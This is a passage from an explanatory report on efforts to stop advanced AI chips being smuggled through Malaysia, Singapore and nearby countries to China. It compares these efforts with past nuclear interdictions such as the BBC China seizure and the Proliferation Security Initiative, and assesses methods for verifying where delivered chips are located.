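Malaysia instead used its 2010 export law. On 14 July 2025 its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transshipping or moving American AI chips through the country would immediately need a permit. The ministry relied on the law's catch-all provision, which requires anyone who knows or reasonably suspects that an unlisted good will be put to a forbidden use to give 30 days' notice. The provision was aimed at weapons of mass destruction, so a court might doubt that it covers a server for training a chatbot. The ministry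 said the permit would close a gap while it considered adding the chips to the control list.

Sixteen months later, the government was still trying to find out whether chips had left the country. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that on 13 November 2026 the trade ministry was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips and, if so, whether lawfully. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that six days later a deputy minister told Parliament about a review of chip shipments. The permit requirement should at least have given officials a list of lawful re-exports, but smugglers have no reason to apply for permits.

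Malaysian officials may also have missed an earlier warning. One of them allegedly received an email in 2024 about EarthMade's servers going on to China. In November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Malaysia had received no evidence of data-centre tenants re-exporting chips illegally. That could be true even if the official did receive the email, since the servers may never have been in a data centre.

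### The licence for five countries

The November 2026 US rule relies less on transit countries. The 2023 headquarters rule had left exporters to find out who owned a buyer in Malaysia. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) notes that the retreat from the diffusion rule made even that requirement unclear for a time.

Almost every non-American buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now needs a licence, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can question a buyer before the chips leave, even if the exporter has noticed nothing wrong. Smugglers may respond by moving to a sixth country. BIS anticipated this by allowing the commerce secretary to add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser, but officials still have to notice the new route first.

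The rule is in force, but BIS may still revise it. According to Morrison Foerster, the public can comment until 19 January 2027, and some shipments already on their way had a 30-day grace period. The table compares the rule with the earlier measures.

| Measure | Who has to act | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1540 (2004) | Every UN member | Controls on exports and transit of goods related to weapons of mass destruction | Binding; the review committee's mandate runs to 2032 |
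| UAE export law (2007) | Exporters and re-exporters in the UAE | A licence for strategic goods | Replaced by a 2021 decree-law |
| Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act (2010) | Exporters, shippers and brokers in Malaysia | A permit for listed goods, and for others under a catch-all | In force |
| Malaysia's AI chip measure (2025) | Anyone sending American AI chips out of or through Malaysia | A permit under the 2010 act | Announced with immediate effect in July 2025 |
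| US five-country licence (2026) | Exporters and re-exporters anywhere who handle covered chips | A US licence, unless the recipient is American | In force since 19 November as an interim rule |

### Why a transit country might refuse

Malaysia and the UAE are parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and are bound by Resolution 1540, but no treaty or UN resolution obliges them to keep Nvidia chips away from China. BIS argues that China could use such chips to develop better weapons of mass destruction, but the link to weapons is much less direct than it is for centrifuge parts. The United States is also asking other governments to police chips while it licenses some sales to China. A Malaysian official could reasonably ask why his customs service should search for H200s that Washington might have approved.

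Enforcement also costs these countries much more than it did in Khan's day. SCOPE's one-off order was worth RM13 million. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, about 9,500 times as much. Some of those projects depend on demand from Chinese companies.

The best answer to the objection is that these governments want American chips and investors even more than they want Chinese tenants. Washington has used this leverage before. In 2024 the Emirati AI company G42 secured a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft after agreeing to phase out Chinese hardware. Under the November rule, which exempts American companies, countries that "tolerate evasion" risk a lower status in the US export control system, and the people involved risk being blacklisted.

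Several governments responded within days. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said her country did not want to be a transshipment hub and would scrutinise data centres more closely. Singapore defended its reputation and began talks with US officials about the details. Indonesia asked companies how the rule would affect them. Earlier in the year, Indonesian officials had raided the local office of Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company, for an inquiry that the FBI had requested. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

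Malaysia has followed the rule more selectively. Johari told data-centre operators to comply and promised to inform all 117 approved projects of the requirements, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia is also investigating Megaspeed's local unit. The government was preparing an advisory for operators, according to Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026).

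But on 1 December the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told Parliament that there were limits. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he would let the United States require American companies to export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. He would not accept such a condition for Chinese or other foreign companies producing chips for their own markets. The November rule is mostly about chips going into Malaysian data centres, so Anwar seems to have been describing a different part of the negotiations, but his statement still shows that he was willing to let Washington set terms only for American companies.

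The exemption for American companies could make this harder. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warns that the exemption could give American cloud firms an advantage over other data-centre operators in Thailand. If local operators lose business to American competitors, their governments will be more likely to see the controls as trade policy and may put less effort into enforcing them.

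Washington can refuse a licence without Malaysia's help, but once the chips have arrived there, it needs local police to search a warehouse. Johari has said he wants the company's name and the shipping manifests before he acts on a re-export. "We cannot simply accuse," he said. US investigators may hesitate to share such records for fear of warning the suspects. In 2003 the CIA and MI6 shared what they knew about SCOPE, and the Malaysian police briefed their prime minister three days later, but by then Italy already had the cargo.

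## Intercepting shipments: the BBC China and the Proliferation Security Initiative

Italy had the cargo because four governments had together diverted the ship carrying it, the BBC China, on its way from Dubai to Libya. Interdiction like this is usually the last chance to stop goods before delivery. Enforcers need legal grounds for stopping the ship and a tip good enough to identify the right container. A state with authority over the ship or a port must be willing to act. Its officers then have to find the goods, recognise them and decide what to do with them.

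### Five containers at Taranto

American and British intelligence agents had learned that the ship would leave a Gulf state with centrifuge parts for Libya, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*. They had learned this by tracking Khan's network. Mail & Guardian's *Uranium kit seizure pushed Libya to come clean* (2004) reported that the parts were not on the ship's manifest, so the ship's papers alone would not have raised suspicion, and the interception depended on accurate intelligence.

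The law was more complicated. On the high seas, a merchant ship is under the jurisdiction of its flag state, the country where it is registered, and other governments normally need that country's consent to board. *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (2009), a study by former US officials, calls the BBC China German-flagged. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) describes it only as German-owned, which doesn't establish its flag, because a German owner can register a ship in many other countries.

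The ship's owner agreed to help, so nobody had to settle the question. American and British officials approached Germany and Italy, and the United States reportedly asked the Hamburg shipping company to divert the vessel. Officials later called the company "extremely cooperative", DW reported. After the ship passed through the Suez Canal, a US Navy vessel escorted it to Taranto in southern Italy. A state has far more authority over a ship in its own port than over one at sea, so the search could go ahead in Taranto.

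On 4 October 2003 the searchers confiscated five containers. The Inspector General of Police in Malaysia later listed nine types of aluminium part from them, 25,442 parts in all, including 2,208 casings, 2,208 molecular pumps and 4,525 flanges. Libya had ordered 10,000 centrifuges, so at one casing per machine the ship carried casings for about a fifth of them. But it carried only about 2.5 percent of the roughly one million parts in the whole order, and the list included no rotors. The Mail & Guardian exaggerated considerably when it wrote that the ship held thousands of centrifuges.

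The network could probably have replaced the parts, since SCOPE had shipped its entire order within about eight months. The seizure did more damage by showing Libya that the Americans had found its supplier. John Bolton, then in charge of arms control at the US State Department, said the seizure had a "major, perhaps dispositive role" in Libya's decision to give up its weapons programmes that December. Libya had already been in secret talks about the programmes for six months, so the seizure cannot explain why the talks began, but it may have made it harder for Libya to conceal anything.

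Tahir told Malaysian police that other cargo for Libya on the same ship got through. He said it included aluminium castings and a dynamo that Gunes Cire, one of the Turkish engineers, had supplied for Machine Shop 1001. Tahir also said that two weeks after the search he sent Libya electrical cabinets and a voltage regulator from the other Turkish engineer, Selim Alguadis, and that these arrived too.

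These claims rest on Tahir's word, but they are plausible. A dynamo is ordinary industrial equipment, and an officer told which five containers to take has little reason to open others. The intelligence agencies may also have known about the other goods and let them through, perhaps because Libya was already in talks. If Tahir told the truth, one of the best-informed interdictions on record stopped only part of what the network was sending to Libya that month.

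### The missiles that went to Yemen

Ten months earlier, the United States and Spain had stopped a ship carrying Scud missiles but had to release it. American intelligence had tracked the So San from North Korea. On 9 December 2002 a Spanish warship intercepted it in the Arabian Sea, and when the captain refused to stop, Spanish forces boarded by helicopter. They had the right to board because the ship counted as stateless, since it flew no flag and North Korea's registry listed no ship of that name. Under bags of cement they found 15 Scud missiles, 15 warheads and 23 containers of nitric acid for fuel.

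Yemen's embassy in Washington had earlier denied that its government had bought any Scuds from North Korea, but Yemen now insisted that the missiles were its own and protested at the highest levels. Two days after the boarding, the United States released the ship with all its cargo. According to the Congressional Research Service, Spain and the United States had a right to board the ship but no legal basis for seizing the missiles. The former officials put more weight on Yemen's protest. Both probably mattered, since the United States had little legal ground for refusing an angry partner government.

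After the White House studied what had gone wrong, President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) in Krakow on 31 May 2003. In September, the eleven original participants issued a Statement of Interdiction Principles, which covers weapons of mass destruction, the missiles that deliver them and related materials. Participants agree to act against such shipments in their own ports, waters and airspace, to search their own ships, and to "seriously consider" letting others board those ships. They also promise to share information and strengthen their laws.

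The statement is not legally binding, and any state can join PSI by endorsing it. PSI has no secretariat or budget of its own. It also gives no one new powers to stop a ship, so officials have to look for grounds in existing law. The Congressional Research Service calls this the "broken tail-light" approach, after the police officer who stops a suspicious car for a minor fault. A ship's fault may be a false registration or a breach of the port's customs rules. Some Security Council resolutions on North Korea also provide grounds for inspection.

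A ship's statelessness can still give a navy grounds to board it. In June 2026 American forces boarded the Davina, an oil tanker under US sanctions, in the Indian Ocean. AFP's *US forces board sanctioned tanker in Indian Ocean* quotes the military calling it a "right-of-visit boarding" of a stateless vessel. The Americans targeted the tanker for carrying Iranian oil, but sanctions alone would not normally have entitled them to board a foreign ship.

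Many ships fly a flag of convenience, which means that the owner has registered the ship in another country to save on taxes and wages or avoid regulation. The United States therefore signed boarding agreements with 11 flag states between 2004 and 2010, including Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, the three largest registries by tonnage. The flag state typically has two hours to refuse a boarding. In 2011 Belize, another of the 11, let the United States board the Light, according to *Counterproliferation Strategy & the Proliferation Security Initiative*, a commentary from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

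These agreements make boarding quicker, but they don't necessarily allow the boarders to seize the cargo. The Congressional Research Service is unsure whether the So San affair would have ended differently under PSI. PSI also gives no one the right to stop government ships or aircraft, so it would not have allowed anyone to stop the Pakistani C-130 transport plane that reportedly collected missile cargo in North Korea in the summer of 2002.

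### Who joined and who stayed out

By December 2025, 116 states had endorsed the Proliferation Security Initiative's principles, according to its *APER Joint Statement* (2025), issued after an exercise in Tokyo. Some were slow to join. South Korea held off to avoid provoking North Korea, then joined the day after the North's second nuclear test in May 2009. Malaysia endorsed the principles in April 2014, according to NTI, a US group that works to reduce nuclear risks.

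Endorsing PSI may commit a government to little. Cirincione and Williams (2005), in *Putting PSI into Perspective*, found that only 21 of the 60 or more states then supporting PSI had accepted specific commitments or signed boarding agreements. They imagined a network sending centrifuge parts from Malaysia through Dubai to Iran on a Colombian-flagged ship. At the time, PSI could not lawfully have stopped the shipment even if everyone had known about it. The example was plausible, since Khan's network had just used the route from Malaysia to Dubai.

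China is the most important state that has not joined the Proliferation Security Initiative. As of 2018, Pakistan and South Africa had not joined either, and India attended exercises only as an observer. CSIS describes Indonesia, which borders some of the world's busiest shipping lanes, as historically opposed to it. Brazil and Egypt were also on the former officials' 2009 list of important states that had not joined.

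China, India and Pakistan have all questioned whether these interdictions are legal. Ships have a right of innocent passage through other countries' waters, and many governments were wary of anything that might weaken that right or their own sovereignty. Their concern had some basis, because the principles let the participants in an operation decide for themselves which countries are "of proliferation concern". China also objected to the word "interdict" in drafts of Resolution 1540, and the Security Council settled for "cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking".

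These governments had other interests. Chinese companies have supplied Iran's missile programme, so China would help stop its own exports. Pakistan had less to fear than its record might suggest. Boese's *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed* notes that Washington aimed PSI at Iran, North Korea and Syria, not at friendly states such as India and Pakistan that had built covert nuclear procurement networks.

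A state can help intercept shipments without joining the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI). In April 2018 Indonesia detained the Wise Honest, a North Korean ship carrying 25,500 tons of coal in breach of UN sanctions, after another country told it where the coal was going. Indonesia needed good information and a reason to act on it, and it had both without PSI.

### Whose success was it?

At the end of December 2003, the State Department was presenting the BBC China seizure as proof that PSI worked. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, said in February 2004 that the initiative had "already proven its worth" by stopping the parts. Boese challenged this claim in a 2005 Arms Control Today article, *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*. John Wolf, the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at the time of the seizure, told the magazine that the operation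 was "separate" from PSI and came out of earlier efforts to uncover Khan's network. A foreign official familiar with the operation agreed.

Rice, by then secretary of state, was more careful at PSI's second anniversary that May. She said the initiative had provided the "framework for action", and her spokesman acknowledged that other efforts had contributed.

The best evidence for the original claim comes from a German official interviewed by the former officials. He said his government agreed to divert the ship without any particular decision process because it had just committed itself to such action. This is believable, since the Statement of Interdiction Principles was only a month old, and Germany's quick answer was useful. But Germany had stopped such cargoes before PSI existed, and Robert Joseph, one of PSI's architects, wrote the study's preface. Even *The Proliferation Security Initiative*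 concedes that it is difficult to say whether the interdiction would have happened without PSI. Wolf's account seems closer to the truth, though PSI may have saved some time.

In May 2008 the US government gave other countries five more examples of successful interdictions. They are much less dramatic.

| Date | Cargo and destination | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | Coolers for Iran's heavy-water reactor programme | A European government refused an export licence after an American tip |
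| November 2006 | Steel plates for Iran, possibly for missiles | A third country stopped them and returned them to the supplier country |
| February 2007 | Eight vibration test systems and eight humidity chambers for Syria | Port authorities seized them and sent them back to the United States |
| April 2007 | Sodium perchlorate, used to make rocket fuel, for Iran | An Asian government sent it back to the country of origin |
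| June 2007 | Suspected missile cargo on a Syrian plane's round trip to North Korea | A country refused permission to fly over its territory, and the flight did not take place |

None of these cases involved boarding a ship at sea. Boese points out that in two of them, the goods never left the supplier's territory. Four of the transfers were inconsistent with a national export law or a UN resolution, so the governments involved might well have stopped them without PSI.

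Officials have also reported 11 successes in the nine months to May 2005 and about 50 in total by 2009. Outsiders cannot check these figures because governments keep most cases secret to protect their sources and avoid embarrassing their partners. Participants also hide some operations from each other, so the United States does not know the full total either.

Officials also differ on what to count. One US official included any case in which "you stop anything from going to a proliferation destination", while the former official who gave the figure of 50 counted only operations that the participants consciously connected with PSI. A higher count could result from better cooperation, better intelligence or more smuggling. Calculating a success rate would require knowing how many shipments got through.

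CSIS wonders whether the PSI is effective as anything more than a discussion forum, though it thinks such a forum is valuable. That may be a little harsh. Participants held 37 interdiction exercises in the first six years, and at the Tokyo exercise in December 2025, officials from 26 countries practised sharing intelligence and making decisions together. Having already met the person who can order a search probably helps when a ship is due in port the next morning.

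### Taking cargo by force

In November 2025 American special forces boarded a ship several hundred miles off Sri Lanka and seized part of its cargo, which was bound from China to Iran. They did not have to persuade the ship's owner or a port to cooperate. Faucon and Seligman (2025), in *U.S. Forces Raid Ship, Seize Cargo Headed to Iran from China*, report that the goods were dual-use items for companies that buy for Iran's missile programme. The Americans destroyed the goods and let the ship continue, according to Eisenman (2025), in *China Policy Monitor No. 1658*.

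The legal basis for the boarding is unclear. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Intercepts Ship Carrying Chinese Missile Components to Iran* (2025) argues that it complied with Security Council Resolution 1929, which the UN had reimposed on Iran that September. But the resolution calls on states to inspect suspect vessels on their own territory and to cooperate in inspections on the high seas, which falls well short of permitting them to board any ship by force.

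The operation also reduced the trade only slightly. According to the same article, European intelligence sources named four sanctioned ships that had carried 2,000 tons of sodium perchlorate from China to Iran in September and October, reportedly enough for about 500 missiles. In the April 2007 case, an Asian government had turned back a shipment of the same chemical without using special forces.

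American methods have become much more forceful since the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in late February 2026. The United States blockaded Iranian ports and in April extended the blockade to contraband, including metals, pipes and electronic components. *Seized Iranian ship likely carrying equipment deemed dual-use by US, sources say* (Saul, 2026) describes the seizure of the Touska, an Iranian container ship whose crew had ignored warnings for six hours. The ship had loaded containers in southern China and then near Port Klang in Malaysia. Iran called the seizure "armed piracy", and China objected to the "forced interception".

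Xinhua's *U.S. forces disable ship accused of breaching Iran blockade* (2026) reported that the US military said it had redirected 55 ships, disabled three and boarded two by 11 August. AFP had counted six ships fired on by early June, so the military's figures may not cover the whole blockade. The blockade was still under way in late November, when Al-Monitor's *US military fires on ship violating Iran blockade* (2026) reported that US forces had fired on another ship.

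The navy bases these searches on a "belligerent right to visit and search", which exists only in an armed conflict. The United States is not at war with China, and firing on a freighter to stop a few crates of servers would be reckless.

### Catching chips at the airport

On 5 June 2026, Malaysian customs officers inspected cargo in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport and found 72 servers with advanced AI chips. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that the shipping papers described them as "computer components" on their way to another Asian country. On 15 October, officers found 30 more servers in the same zone, worth about $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

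Customs linked at least five cases, involving chips worth more than RM100 million in total, to one syndicate, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026). The chips seized in June and October were together worth RM102 million, so the other cases were probably small. In both seizures, a Malaysian company had facilitated the shipment, and customs called it in to assist the investigation. Officials have not named the final destination.

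Malaysia could seize the servers because of the permit requirement it introduced in July 2025. Before that, an officer who opened the same crates might have had little more than a false description to act on, since owning an Nvidia server is legal in Malaysia. Customs officers in a transit country without such a rule still have no local legal grounds to keep the goods, even if the shipment breaks US law. The So San's missiles reached Yemen because there were no legal grounds to keep them.

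The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) would not give governments a reason to intercept AI chips. Singapore and Malaysia both take part, so American officials already have contacts there, but the initiative covers only goods related to weapons of mass destruction. It would be hard to persuade more than a hundred governments that AI chips belong in that category. Widening PSI's scope might also weaken support for using it to stop nuclear goods.

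Interception is also harder when goods travel by air. The 30 servers seized in October, at about 130 kilograms each, would weigh roughly four tonnes, a modest load for a cargo plane. Cirincione and Williams thought PSI was good at stopping large, visible shipments, such as a boatload of centrifuges, but not small ones. A cargo ship takes more than a week to sail from Dubai to southern Italy, which leaves time to consult several governments and find a port. A flight from Kuala Lumpur to southern China takes about four hours, so it would be half over if a flag state used its full two hours to answer a boarding request.

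Officers can't board a plane in flight, so they would have to intercept the servers at a transit airport. They would need the flight or air waybill number, probably within hours of the booking, and the power to hold cargo overnight without waiting for a minister's approval. They would also need quick access to American licence records, because a smuggled H200 looks the same as a licensed one. Since servers lose value quickly, somebody would have to compensate the owner if the tip was wrong.

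Governments could arrange all of this among a handful of busy airports, and it would be worth doing, but the gains might be modest. If the 102 servers held eight chips each, Malaysia stopped about 800 chips in the two raids. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips into China in 2024.

Goods are usually easier to stop before they are exported. The exporting country can refuse a licence or seize a crate in a warehouse under its own law, without asking another government. Its courts are also more likely to be able to obtain testimony and bank records. In the Gatekeeper case, US law enforcement seized millions of dollars' worth of GPUs, and in the Florida case it stopped two of the four alleged exports.

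Enforcers would still need tips. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a Senate bill, would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*. A freight clerk who noticed a false label would then have a good reason to report it before the plane left.

But the exporting country is not always the United States. The servers that Malaysia seized in October came from another Asian country, so American officers could not have stopped them at a US port. To stop them earlier, the US government would have had to persuade that country to act or the seller to refuse the order.

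## Checking that delivered goods are where the papers say

Many AI chips reach South-East Asia lawfully, so nobody has grounds to stop them on the way. The licence and shipping records cannot show where the chips go after they arrive. To find out, someone has to check in person or have the chips report their location.

### What an end-use check consists of

US officials call such a visit an end-use check. BIS makes some of these checks before it grants a licence, to see whether the buyer exists and could plausibly use the goods. A check after delivery is essentially a stocktake. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the company first send in its licence, end-use statement, delivery records, a map of its server racks, a list of serial numbers and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. At the data centre, the inspectors read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips,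 compare them with the list and photograph what they find. They report any discrepancy, which may lead to another visit or count against the company's next licence.

Inspectors need a reliable list to check the goods against, and they often don't have one. BIS knows how many chips exporters have declared for a buyer, but only as running totals of shipments. US record-keeping rules don't generally require a data centre to keep an inventory. The exception is data centres in BIS's "validated end user" programme, which spares them individual licences but requires them to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

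American inspectors abroad also need consent from the company and usually from the host government. Under a BIS policy in place since October 2022, if a government stalls a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes buying American goods harder. After another 60 days, it can move the company to the Entity List.

Nobody could have run this kind of check on Khan's customers. No government had recorded serial numbers for the parts, and a casing in a Libyan warehouse sent no signal that revealed its location. Inspectors saw Libya's parts only after Libya decided to show them. Used machines sometimes carried evidence of where they had been. In 2003 IAEA inspectors swabbed equipment in Iran and found particles of highly enriched uranium, and they later concluded that most of the uranium had probably arrived on parts from Pakistan. But the particles showed only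 a machine's past locations, and inspectors had to find the machine before they could swab it.

An AI chip has a serial number, and advanced models also contain a secret cryptographic key that can be used to verify their identity electronically. A label is much easier to copy than a key. According to prosecutors, the defendants in the largest US chip case copied labels in large numbers.

### The dummy servers

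Federal prosecutors in New York allege that the scheme involved about $2.5 billion worth of servers, bought in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. At roughly $300,000 a server, that is about 1,700 machines weighing more than 200 tonnes, so a visitor to the declared site ought to have noticed their absence.

The group allegedly filled the gap with what the Justice Department called "non-working, physical replicas" (quoted in *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips*, 2026). The replicas carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. Members of the group allegedly showed them to the server maker's auditors and to a US government inspector. Avellar and Grunewald note that, according to the March indictment, one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during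 the inspection.

That indictment charged Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun and Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro. On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed an updated version, which the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The new version again charges Liaw and Chang and adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese executive, but does not include Sun as a defendant.

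Shao allegedly paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company, and its customers, then coordinated their shipment to China. He also allegedly used his own companies as a front. One of them develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to the Justice Department's account in The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) lists three conspiracy counts against each defendant: violating the Export Control Reform Act, smuggling goods and defrauding the United States.

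These are still allegations. Liaw, a 71-year-old American citizen, is awaiting trial and has not pleaded guilty. Shao and Chang are at large and have not entered pleas.

In *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, Oreskovic (2026) writes that the December charges appear to be the first in which US law enforcement officially links Megaspeed to chip smuggling. Megaspeed had earlier denied wrongdoing. The indictment refers to a publicly traded American server manufacturer but does not name Super Micro. Super Micro is not a defendant, and it responded to the March charges by pointing to its compliance programme.

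Prosecutors do not accuse Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of direct involvement either. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in early December that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because the chips probably leaked from its "customer's customer's customer". That is a fair description of the resale chain in general, but it fits this case less well because Liaw co-founded the company that built the servers, which buys directly from Nvidia.

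Huang testified that Nvidia had at some point put Megaspeed on a do-not-ship list. An earlier Fortune report on the hearing said the reason was that Megaspeed would not open some boxes. Such a refusal is an excellent reason to stop selling, and a seller can act on it without a search warrant.

But a government inspector or an outside auditor would have been better placed than Nvidia to decide whether Megaspeed's boxes needed opening.

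The alleged deception worked because the visitors relied on labels. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check company representatives' identities against names submitted in advance, inspect the stickers for tampering, and test that the equipment works. They rate site visits "high" for effectiveness, but if the allegations are true, that rating is justified only when someone turns on a server during the visit.

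The inspections may have had some value because they allegedly forced the group to obtain replicas, label them and put an impostor in the room, all of which would be hard to explain innocently to a jury. But the replicas presumably cost very little compared with $510 million of servers.

### Checking from a desk

Governments can't send someone to every data centre, so Avellar and Grunewald also compare several ways of checking from a distance. The simplest is to trace a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to the final building through contracts, bills of lading and warehouse records. Software can now do much of the reading. Tracing can catch an American company selling directly to a forbidden customer, but following chips through foreign resellers requires access to the resellers' records.

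Checking goods by video is cheaper than travelling to the site. An auditor can watch through fixed cameras, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites with cameras in tamper-indicating containers, or direct the data centre's staff to carry a camera to a particular rack and open it. Either feed could be faked, because software can now generate convincing video in real time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using cameras with built-in identity certificates and placing them so that each films another. During a tour, the auditor can also ask staff to do something unscripted, such as hold up a code he has just read out.

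These precautions make faking harder, but a clean video does not clear a whole company. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors in Iraq concentrated on the facilities the country had declared and missed a secret weapons programme. The agency has since learned to draw on a much wider range of information about each country.

### Asking for a chip back

Avellar and Grunewald's most unusual proposal is that BIS pick chips at random by serial number and ask their owners to send them in. An owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would check and return it. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation.

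The request has to name the chip, because an owner who could choose which one to send would send one he still had. An inspector who samples the racks has the same problem, since he sees only the machines that are in them. If BIS names chips at random, a fairly small sample can expose a large diversion. When a tenth of a company's chips have gone, each request has a 90 percent chance of naming a chip the company still has. The chance that 30 requests all do so is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 percent, so BIS would have about a 96 percent chance of asking for at least one missing chip. If only 1 percent of the chips had gone, the same 30 requests would have a 26 percent chance.

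Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden on owners would be slight, because data centres replace faulty chips anyway. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which found that about 0.45 percent needed physical replacement each year. At that rate, a data centre with 2,000 chips would replace about nine a year. Thirty requests a year would more than triple the number of chips its staff had to remove, so the burden is slight only if BIS asks each owner for a few chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could reduce the burden by lending replacements from a reserve stock.

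The embassy would need secure storage and staff who can tell a real chip from a replica or a relabelled one. The deadline also has to be short, since an owner could fly a chip back from China within a day. Still, an owner who has sold a chip to a customer in China may find it hard to get it back in time. Starting with a few countries, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, would keep the cost down.

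### Timing a chip's reply

A delay-based check times a chip's reply to a message to work out how far away the chip can be. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old answer.

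Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The message has to go out and back, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds means the chip is at most 100*t* kilometres away. If a server in Singapore gets its reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of it. The table gives the shortest possible round trip from Singapore, using approximate straight-line distances.

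| Location of chip | Distance from Singapore | Shortest round trip in fibre |
|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 310 km | 3 ms |
| Jakarta | 900 km | 9 ms |
| Bangkok | 1,400 km | 14 ms |
| Hainan island, southern China | 2,000 km | 20 ms |
| Shanghai | 3,800 km | 38 ms |

Real replies take longer, because cables bend, equipment along the way adds delay and the chip needs time to sign. A chip in Kuala Lumpur might take 6 or 7 milliseconds to reply, which is still far too fast for one in Shanghai. The check can prove that a chip is close to the server but not that it is far away, because a slow reply could also come from a nearby chip on a congested network.

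An operator can easily add delay, but that only makes his chip look more distant. Avellar and Grunewald warn that he might also reduce the delay by using unusually fast private lines, which would fool an inspector who had estimated the distance from ordinary internet speeds. The speed of light would still limit how far away the chip could be. Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond through air, 1.5 times as fast as in glass, so a very cautious inspector could allow 150*t* kilometres instead. A 10-millisecond reply would then put the chip within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore, which still rules out Hainan and Shanghai.

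Thailand is harder to cover. A chip in Bangkok is too far from Singapore to reply to a server there within 10 milliseconds, so it needs a server nearby. But the southern tip of China's Yunnan province is little more than 800 kilometres from Bangkok, so the inspector would have to accept only faster replies and would probably get more false alarms. This is one reason Avellar and Grunewald want dense networks of servers near places where diversion is likely.

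They estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run. Even the higher annual figure would buy only about 42 AI servers. Developers have already built a basic version for the H100.

The check also works only if the chip's key stays secret and whoever controls the landmark server is honest, since that person could falsify the times. It can't detect a chip in a crate, because a chip has to be switched on and connected to reply. The servers in the New York case allegedly went to China within weeks, perhaps before anyone at the declared site had plugged them in. A delay check would not have tracked them there, but somebody could have noticed that hundreds of expensive machines had never reported.

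For that, officials need a register of which chips should be reporting and from where, and a rule requiring a visit when a chip hasn't reported for a long time. The table compares the methods, with effectiveness ratings from Avellar and Grunewald.

| Method | What it proves | Cost | Main weakness | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | The records agree with each other | Low | Forged papers and foreign resales | Low |
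| Site visit | Which machines are there that day | High; inspectors must travel | Replicas, especially if nobody switches them on | High |
| Fixed cameras | What happens in the filmed area | Moderate, mostly for installation | Synthetic video | Medium |
| Guided video tour | What staff can show on request | Lower than a visit | Synthetic video; staff hold the camera | Medium |
| Random return request | The owner can produce a named chip quickly | Shipping, secure storage and trained staff | Replicas and swapped labels | High |
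| Delay-based check | A working chip is within a certain distance | Up to $12.5 million a year for the servers | No reply until the chip is in use | High |

None of these methods shows who is using a chip. A server that replies promptly from Kuala Lumpur may be training a model for a company in Shanghai. To detect that, an auditor would have to examine the cloud provider's records of how much computing power it supplies to each customer, a check that Avellar and Grunewald rate "medium".

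### Nvidia's tracking software

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, which had until then been optional (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are newer cloud providers that mainly rent out AI chips.

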